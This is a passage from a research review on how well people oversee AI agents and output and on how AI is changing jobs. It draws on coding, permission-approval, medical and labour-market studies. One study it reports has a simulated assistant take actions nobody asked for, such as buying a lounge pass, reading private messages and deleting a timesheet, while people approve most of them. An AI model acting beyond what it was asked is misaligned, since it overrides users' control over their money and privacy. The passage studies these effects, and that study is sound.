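In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about times they had accepted AI output without careful checking. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter. Others realised only afterwards, including one whose AI had cited an article that didn't exist. People could also be busy with an agent without thinking about the content, such as one who described long exchanges made up mostly of replies like "this did not work, fix this".

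The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For another two, its code contained an error that made the built-in checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. For the last two, the code contained an error that the checks missed. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in their work.

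Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight means they find and fix errors.

Participants fixed the error in 28 (39%) of the 71 usable results from tasks with a hidden error. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't.

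Nearly everyone did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the error:

| How far the person got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed by other routes |

In one task, for example, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases people checked only in general ways, such as by asking the agent to look over its own work. In five others they had the revealing result on their screen but didn't see what it meant. Most of these people would have seemed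 careful if judged by the number of checks in a log.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though fixing the error must have taken some of the extra time. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the error than their confidence was. The 16 people who fixed one hidden error and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed it.

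The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often after that, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement, since one participant decided that the questions might contain a trap.

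Seeing the agent fail may also sharpen attention, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced those 11 errors, and the small numbers probably exaggerate the drop. If the warning had simply worn off, we would expect people to return to the 39% they fixed before seeing any visible failure, rather than fall to 9%.

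The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. A third of the tasks contained a hidden error, probably a far higher share than reviewers of a good agent see, and people who rarely see errors may be less suspicious. On the other hand, participants had nothing at stake, and one admitted to making less effort because of that.

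### Approving actions nobody asked for

People can also fail to stop an agent when the problem is clearly visible. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The screen described each action in plain language.

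Participants worked under one of three arrangements. Some approved or refused each action. Some saw only the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them. The others first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | People | Approved, when asked about an unrequested action | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
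|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer passes some on | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| Person's own rules | 35 | 67% | 60% |

Across the three groups, 386 unrequested actions went ahead, and a person had explicitly approved 371 of them. The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which blocked nothing in advance and left them to decide later. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

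Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone allowed one unrequested action, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%. But other approvals went against what participants had said before the simulation about how the assistant should handle various actions. In the group with its own rules, 56 of the later requests were for actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

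People might have approved more under their own rules because writing the rules made them feel already protected, but the experiment can't test this. Yan assigned the last participants in this group without randomisation, although the result was similar among the randomised participants alone. The money and messages were imaginary, so approving an action had no real consequences. People who decided every action spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or eight seconds each, which is enough time to read a sentence but hardly enough to consider whether the action matters.

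### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors and nurses also accept a lot of bad advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped, as it did for the programmers, but the very experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half the time after bad advice.

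*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. In an earlier study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. They were judging images in their own specialty, so they could form an opinion without help, which may be harder with a short written case. People seem to need an independent way to reach an answer before their distrust of an AI changes what they do.

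### Fatigue and lost practice

Careful reviewers may become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

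Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely while approving more. However, the agents received updates during those months, and better code also attracts fewer comments. The study did not measure whether the code improved. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because requests were piling up.

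The evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills is mixed. The best of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors who become worse at spotting growths themselves are less able to notice what the AI misses. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterward.

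A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% of colonoscopies before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change from before to after in either group.

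The doctors generally used the AI for a few hundred procedures at most, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 after they stopped using it, so a moderate loss of skill could have gone undetected. A few hundred procedures are also a poor guide to what happens after ten years. Skill loss from overseeing AI therefore remains plausible, but nobody has shown that it is general or how fast it happens.

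### What a reviewer is worth as agents multiply

The earlier invoice example assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. With 2% of payments wrong and a loss of $500 each time, a $4 check saved $6, so the reviewer has to catch at least 40% for the check to pay for itself. A reviewer who did only as well as the programmers did with their hidden errors, catching 39%, would save $3.90 per check, a net loss of ten cents. At the programmers' first-round rate of 28%, the check would save only $2.80. Invoices aren't Python tasks, but a company that has never measured its reviewers could easily be spending more on checks than they save.

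Adding agents makes the problem worse. Suppose one reviewer costs $320 for an eight-hour day, each agent makes 20 payments a day, and the reviewer has to check them all. The catch rates here are assumptions:

| Agents | Minutes per payment | Errors caught | Errors caught per day | Money saved per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 0.96 | $480 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 3 | 30% | 0.96 | $480 | 2.24 |
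| 16 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.64 | $320 | 5.76 |

With eight agents, the reviewer saves as much money as with four, but three and a half times as many errors get through. With 16, the reviewer saves barely enough to cover their wage. A manager who counted only the payments checked would think the reviewer had become four times as productive.

The reviewer could instead keep spending six minutes on each payment but check only 80 of the 320. If the 80 are chosen at random, the reviewer saves $480 again. If software picked out the 80 riskiest payments, and these contained 80% of the errors, the reviewer would catch about three errors a day and save more than $1,500. Software that sorts the payments could therefore make a human reviewer more valuable, although nobody would catch the errors in the 240 left unchecked.

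Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion with a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 checks, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The result follows from an assumption about how fast reviewers tire, not from tests with people, so it can't be used to find a particular company's limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure reveals it.

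### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of agents weakens people's attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that current products do little to prevent this. They also describe a hypothetical feedback loop, which they don't measure. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of what they do. If tired users approve smooth, easily skimmed summaries, training will produce more of them, making the next reviewer's job even harder. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may be a sign of fatigue.

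They want developers and employers to take the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they suggest many ways to do it. A reviewer could write down a judgement before seeing the agent's. The agent could present related actions as one batch. Employers could plant known errors, enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

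The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Planted errors look promising, since the programmers did much better after seeing their results. But attention may fade after one good task, so reviewers would probably need this feedback often. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could also use the results to punish people.

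Writing down a judgement first should protect against bad suggestions like those in the mammogram experiment, but it uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer. Yan's experiment is another reason for caution, because letting people write their own rules gave them less control, even though it sounded like it would give them more.

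Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. There is some evidence of adaptation, however. The programmers improved within a single session, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets Anthropic's usage logs as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. Neither finding shows that adaptation continues over months of work.

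Another objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that regulations already require oversight.

### Handing over the routine checks

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that if people can't properly check code that agents write, companies should stop requiring them to. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing one another's code, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for a response. Monperrus argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost. Under this proposal, an independent agent would approve routine changes, while people would decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which somebody has to be legally accountable.

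The essay contains no new data, but the experiments support its claim that mandatory human review of AI-written code gives less assurance than it appears to. The essay's word for that assurance, "illusory", is too strong, since people fixed 39% of the hidden errors, and advanced programmers fixed more than half.

The best evidence for dividing work this way comes from breast screening. In a randomised Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, AI sorted the scans so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Sánchez, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than under double reading. In screening for diabetic eye disease, an AI system worked without a specialist rechecking its results and detected 87.2% of cases in a trial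 of 900 people. Both systems do one narrow task, and researchers could find out later which patients were ill. Software teams, by contrast, often never learn whether a change they approved caused a later failure.

The weaker part of Monperrus's plan is the role it leaves for people. They would see only the hardest changes, without having read the ordinary ones that teach a reviewer how the system works, much like Bainbridge's operator who is called in unprepared. Monperrus suggests pair programming and mentoring to pass on team knowledge, but someone would have to schedule these. Routine review gives practice as a by-product, and junior staff stand to lose the most practice without it.

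Monperrus also concedes that AI reviewers can miss defects, and proposes that several independent agents, possibly based on different models, review each change and agree before it goes through. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, as Catalini and colleagues warned. For security problems, Monperrus proposes using specialised models. Reviewers can also share blind spots with each other, which makes their agreement less reliable. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If they share every blind spot, the figure is still 10%, and the two extra reviewers catch nothing more. The true figure is somewhere in between, and a company has to measure it on its own code.

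### What a better AI reviewer leaves for people

Requiring agreement also creates work. If each of the three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of good changes, at least one objects to about 14% of them, and people have to decide on these changes unless the company rejects them all. The AI reviewer in Yan's experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but also three that the user needed. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped every unrequested action but also more than a quarter of the useful ones. When a person decided instead, most of the useful ones went ahead, but so did 46% of the unrequested ones. A better reviewer might have let the three useful actions through without asking, but it still couldn't know whether a particular traveller wants a $25 lounge pass unless the traveller had told it.

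For plain mistakes, a good enough AI reviewer removes the need for a person to check each case. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day with 20 errors, and an AI reviewer catches 19. About one in a thousand of the remaining payments is wrong, so having a person check each one would cost $4 and prevent an average of 30 cents in losses. Checking a random 50 a day would also help little, because the human reviewer would find an error only about once every 33 working days. If the AI reviewer got much worse, the company might not notice for weeks.

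An employee could test the AI reviewer in an afternoon by giving it 100 invoices with known errors and counting how many it catches. Mitchell and colleagues propose this planted-error test for people, and it takes far fewer hours than reading payments. But the employee has to think of realistic errors, including kinds the AI reviewer has never seen, and that gets harder for someone who no longer handles invoices.

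## How has the content of people's work changed so far?

Most people who check AI output probably do it as part of a job they already had, so job titles and headcounts don't show how their work has changed. Researchers have to ask workers which tasks now take less time, which take more and which are new. Software engineers have given the most detailed answers, though many described AI tools much weaker than today's agents.

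### Less time writing code

In October 2024 and April 2025, Vella and Blincoe asked software engineers whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using an AI coding assistant. In the second round, 82% of the 101 respondents said they spent less time writing code, and only 2% said more.

Reviewing code was the only task that engineers reported doing more of on average, and the increase was slight, at 3.15 on a scale where 3 means "about the same" and 5 means "much more". Testing averaged below 3, so engineers felt they were testing less even though an AI was writing more of the code.

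The researchers then compared three creation tasks (designing, writing and restructuring code) with three verification tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging). Over the six months, the balance moved modestly but reliably towards verification, though neither group of tasks changed reliably by itself. The balance can move without anyone checking more. If an engineer cuts writing from 20 hours a week to ten and still checks for ten, verification rises from a third of the combined time to half.

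In both rounds, 69% of engineers felt they spent less time on the six tasks overall. Their written comments suggest where some of the time went. One engineer described having to "coach" the AI, and another described recognising when it had lost the thread and stopping it. Vella and Blincoe call this *supervisory engineering work* and divide it into three activities:

- **Directing:** saying what is wanted, supplying context, and trying again when the output misses the point.
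- **Evaluating:** reading the output and deciding what to accept, change or throw away.
- **Correcting:** fixing errors and fitting the output into the existing code.

An engineer who spends a morning doing this might not report more "reviewing", because the word usually means reading a colleague's finished work. That would explain why the reviewing score barely changed. But nobody asked the engineers how many hours they spent directing or correcting, and some of the missing time may have been saved. Vella and Blincoe present the category as an interpretation for others to test.

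In both rounds, 84% of engineers said AI had improved their productivity, but the share who said it had worsened their mental effort, their concentration or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Lost concentration was the most common complaint, which makes sense if coding becomes a cycle of prompting, waiting and judging.

Vella and Blincoe call this a "productivity-experience paradox", which is a strong name for the result. On average, engineers still rated all three aspects as better with AI than without it, and feedback speed improved. The average declines in concentration and mental effort were small and could be due to chance. However, the study included only people who were still using AI, so it left out engineers who had given up on it in frustration.

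The most popular tools in the study were GitHub Copilot, which many engineers used to complete lines of code, and ChatGPT. An engineer working with them makes a decision every minute or so. Someone who gives an agent a day's work makes fewer, larger decisions, and the study can't show how that person divides their time.

### Programming with and without AI in 2026

More recently, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, between June and September 2026 for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Respondents rated how well 26 statements described them when programming with AI and when programming without it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the averages.

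| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I enter a state of deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I control the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
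| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

In the last row, 20 respondents rated the statement higher with AI and 16 rated it lower. This may be consistent with 82% spending less time writing code, because the ratings don't measure hours and someone can produce as many blocks of code as before in half the time. Respondents may also disagree about whether code that an agent wrote on their instructions counts as theirs.

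The fall in code review is more surprising, since many practitioners expect to do more of it. No respondent reported reviewing more of other developers' code with AI. However, none of the 26 statements mentions directing an AI or checking its output, so the survey gives a good list of what has shrunk in the job but doesn't show what has grown in its place.

Some of the changes would make oversight harder. Respondents said they lost track of what code was supposed to do more often when using AI, and had less control over its design. They also seemed less likely to run a program and check that it was correct, though this could be due to chance.

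People with at least five years' experience reported much larger differences than newer programmers. They may have lost more, or they may have more experience of working without AI to compare with. Twelve of the 14 newer programmers had spent two years or less programming without AI.

The researchers separately analysed the answers of nine other respondents who had never programmed with AI. These nine expected to write far less original code with it, a fall of 1.67 points, while people who used AI reported almost no change. Nine people are too few to prove much, but researchers rarely ask the same question of people who use AI and people who can only guess at its effects.

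### More output at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed the company's Claude Code logs. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more.

They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and small repairs that nobody had found time for. If the averages can be multiplied, about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27) was new in this sense. Most of it is ordinary engineering that now takes little enough time to be worth doing, though someone still has to check it.

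More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They worked through the rest with Claude and validated what it produced, especially when the stakes were high. Some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to oversee its work by cleaning up its code or making sense of code they hadn't written.

After Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, they completed 67% more code changes per person per day. If a colleague has to review each change, an engineer who used to spend five hours a week on reviews would now need more than eight to review with the same care. Small fixes are quicker to review, so the real increase is probably smaller. Anthropic couldn't tell from its data whether people spent the time they saved on more engineering, on reviewing Claude's output or on something other than work.

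The work staff kept for themselves was also changing. They said they rarely gave Claude high-level design work, but design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in six months. The number of actions Claude took between human inputs also rose, from about 10 to about 20. In Anthropic's later study of coding sessions, people still made most of the planning decisions.

These employees work for the company that makes the tool, had early access to it, and were using mid-2025 models. Their experience is better evidence of how heavy use changes a job than of what most engineers were doing at the time.

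### Tasks lost and gained across the workforce

In a March 2026 survey of about 2,000 US adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over some of their tasks and 15% said it had created new ones, as Wilkins reported for Futurism in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) gives figures of 27% and 21% for employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

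Epoch AI adds that nearly half of those with new tasks hadn't lost any old ones. So out of 100 users in the whole group, roughly 16 had only lost tasks, 10 had only gained them, 11 had done both and 63 had done neither.

Wilkins takes the figures to mean that AI is displacing work faster than it is making workers more productive. But the figures count people rather than hours of work, and a person might lose ten minutes of summarising and gain a day of data analysis. Epoch AI didn't collect details of the new tasks, so it is unknown how many involve checking AI output.

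Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a second survey, conducted in July, that asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most commonly data analysis. A manager in this position may do no more supervising than before, because she now checks the AI's analysis instead of a colleague's, but the colleague has lost part of their job.

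Workers in the July survey also reported using 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor edits, and heavily reworking or mostly redoing only 5%. They reported using only 6% without any change, but editing an output doesn't prove that someone read all of it. About one in six tasks took longer with AI than before, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether this was because of the AI or because people were doing more or better work.

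AI still saves many people little time. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Of those who had used it at work in the past week, a quarter thought it had saved them less than an hour, and 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours.

### What the new tasks are

The best evidence on new tasks comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers. Each answer is linked to official records of the person's occupation, earnings and hours. The 2026 version focuses more than earlier versions on how work is reorganised, but its latest survey dates from late 2024, when most people were using chatbots.

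About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version or trained people, the share was about 17%. Workers described the new tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the ones related to AI into groups (the rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%):

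| Kind of new task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating content | 42% | Marketing staff prompt a chatbot for product descriptions and revise the results |
| Reviewing quality, ethics and compliance | 35% | Teachers try to detect homework written by AI |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | Developers adjust coding assistants to their project; lawyers write rules for using AI |

If review tasks are spread evenly among the people with new tasks, about 3% of chatbot users (0.35 × 8%) had a new review task where the employer did nothing, and about 6% where it was active. Some of these tasks aren't oversight of an AI system. For example, a teacher who checks homework for signs of ChatGPT is checking on students, and doesn't direct the AI or answer for what it does. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly of this kind. The review category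 also leaves out some oversight, such as a lawyer setting limits on AI by writing rules for its use, which the researchers count as fitting AI into the workplace.

Employers seem to influence which tasks appear. Review and compliance tasks were especially common among trained workers, while drafting and brainstorming were more common in workplaces that only encouraged chatbot use. Training may teach people to look for problems, or companies with more to lose from a mistake may be more likely to train their staff.

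The new tasks don't seem to have lengthened the working week. Chatbot users' recorded hours hardly changed compared with those of similar non-users, and 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. But official records could miss unpaid work, such as an evening a teacher spends checking essays for signs of AI use.

Humlum and Vestergaard chose the 11 occupations because chatbots can help with much of the work in them. The shares would almost certainly have been lower across the whole Danish workforce in 2024, and they are probably higher in the same occupations today.

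### Customer support: cutting jobs and changing course

Customer support staff have been told to expect harder cases as AI takes the easy ones. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to handle simple requests so that staff could deal with matters "that need empathy and experience", according to ITPro. At the end of July 2025, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

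Weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. A spokesperson quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* said the bank had made an error in its assessment and that "the roles were not redundant". The staff's union said call volumes had been rising. Both claims about calls could be true. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more, staff still have 1,000 extra calls to answer, and those are probably the harder ones.

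The Swedish payments company Klarna is a more famous example, but it changed course less than the headlines suggest. In early 2024 it launched a chatbot that it said did the work of more than 700 full-time agents. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), published in Fortune in May 2025, reported that the company was recruiting people because relying on AI had led to "lower quality". Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it had given cost too much weight in its decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

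The pilot had just two agents at that point, who worked remotely and logged in when needed, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which cited Bloomberg. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reported in 2026 that Klarna as a whole had shrunk from around 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000, and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

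Klarna's new support staff handle the complex cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. The article also describes Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores and has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. Ingka retrained many of its support workers as interior design advisers, a job that does not involve overseeing the chatbot.

Support staff at the bank and at Klarna handle what the AI can't, which is one part of oversight. They already took difficult calls before the bot, so the mix of calls has changed more than the role. Headcount figures are much easier to find than figures on how staff divide their day between difficult calls and checking the bot's answers.

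### A new role or more review?

Vella and Blincoe argue that supervisory engineering is more than extra review, because an engineer directs the AI before there is anything to review. They also think it differs from supervising an industrial plant, because an engineer has to judge each piece of code on its merits, while a plant operator can compare a reading with a target. The engineer also decides, prompt by prompt, which parts of the work to give the AI.

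Senior engineers, however, have long explained what they wanted to junior colleagues and corrected the results, so supervising an AI is familiar to them. Much the same is true of the managers who moved a task from a coworker to AI. For a junior engineer who has never supervised anyone, the role is new.

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Mali and colleagues, programmers using an AI assistant spent 22.4% of their time checking its suggestions and 51.5% on all activities specific to the assistant, including checking. Oversight therefore took between about a fifth and a half of a coding session, depending on whether it includes writing prompts. The study had no comparison group working without the assistant, so some of that time may have replaced reading documentation or thinking about the problem.

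Those shares are far higher than the 3% to 6% of Danish chatbot users with a new review task, partly because programmers use AI more intensively and partly because people don't describe checking as a new task when it is part of an old one. A lawyer who now corrects contracts drafted by a chatbot would probably still say that she writes contracts. Surveys about new tasks will miss most of this kind of oversight.

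Records of developers' work suggest that review has become a larger part of existing jobs. Vella and Blincoe cite a study by Xu and colleagues that compared open-source projects before and after GitHub Copilot arrived. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own, although nobody had given them a new role. Less experienced contributors accounted for most of the overall gain in output.

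## Are hiring and employment moving as people expected?

Many practitioners expect AI to leave people with senior work, such as writing specifications, checking results and signing off. Employers who agreed would presumably plan to increase their hiring of experienced people. In mid-2026, however, more German managers planned to reduce such hiring than to increase it.

### What managers plan

For *Will AI Replace Juniors*, the economists Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany sent a one-page questionnaire to 11,748 German companies in manufacturing and in information-based businesses such as software, media and tax advice. They analysed 1,435 replies, probably mostly from chief executives and other senior managers. Respondents rated how they expected AI to affect their company's hiring over the next two years, from 1 (decrease substantially) to 5 (increase substantially), with 3 meaning no effect.

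| | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to hire fewer | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| Expect no effect | 63% | 65% |
| Expect to hire more | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Average answer | 2.68 | 2.83 |

Before seeing any answers, Rost and Stephany predicted that the average for experienced staff would be above 3, because companies would need experts to judge what AI produces. The average was clearly below 3. Managers expect a shift towards experienced people only in the sense that they expect to cut hiring of them less than hiring of others.

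The same questionnaire included an experiment in which managers imagined needing extra long-term capacity for entry-level tasks. A random half read that the tasks were standardised, such as data maintenance or simple research. The others read that the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. They all then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, and how important it was that a person critically review the AI's results.

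Complex tasks lowered managers' willingness to use AI by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, from about 3.2 to 2.7, but raised their rating of the importance of human review by only 0.15 points. The rise was small partly because managers already rated review at 4.32 for simple tasks, which left little room for an increase.

So managers think human review is very important but don't plan to hire more of the people best able to do it. These answers are compatible. Suppose a senior accountant spends ten hours a week checking the work of four juniors. If AI takes over the work of two juniors and produces the same amount, the accountant still has about ten hours of checking to do. The firm needs a second checker only if there is much more work to check or each piece takes much longer to check.

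The survey is therefore evidence against the belief that supervising AI will soon create many senior jobs, at least in these industries. It doesn't show that senior staff will do less supervising, because a company can give the work to people it already employs. It also counts companies rather than jobs, so a few fast-growing companies could hire more experienced people than all the cautious ones cut.

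Managers' forecasts also varied with how their companies were doing. Among companies whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of companies with mixed or stable revenue. Struggling companies may be keener to save on wages, or their managers may be attributing to AI some cuts they would have made anyway.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

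The best-known evidence on employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and by how exposed an occupation is to AI. They found no widespread job loss. But by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among the same age group in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

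A 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere.

Companies seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. If so, the people most affected are young applicants who aren't hired, and workers' fears for their junior colleagues may be misplaced.

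The pattern among occupations partly fits what practitioners expect. The declines are largest where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mostly use AI to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on *codified* knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. We'd expect this if judgement keeps its value, though we can't tell from the payroll records whether those experienced workers spend their time overseeing AI.

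Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Accounting for education shrinks the gaps, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. Accounting for changes in each company's overall hiring also makes the results more sensitive to technical choices.

Employment also fell among young workers without a bachelor's degree. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data to early 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure rose as AI improved. In the top quarter, employment of workers under 30 fell by roughly 9% on average from the first half of 2023, and by about 15% among those without a bachelor's degree. In the bottom quarter, employment of both groups grew slightly. Customer service representatives accounted for about a third of the net loss in the top quarter.

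### Remote work and interest rates

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the fall in early-career hiring than AI does. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026).

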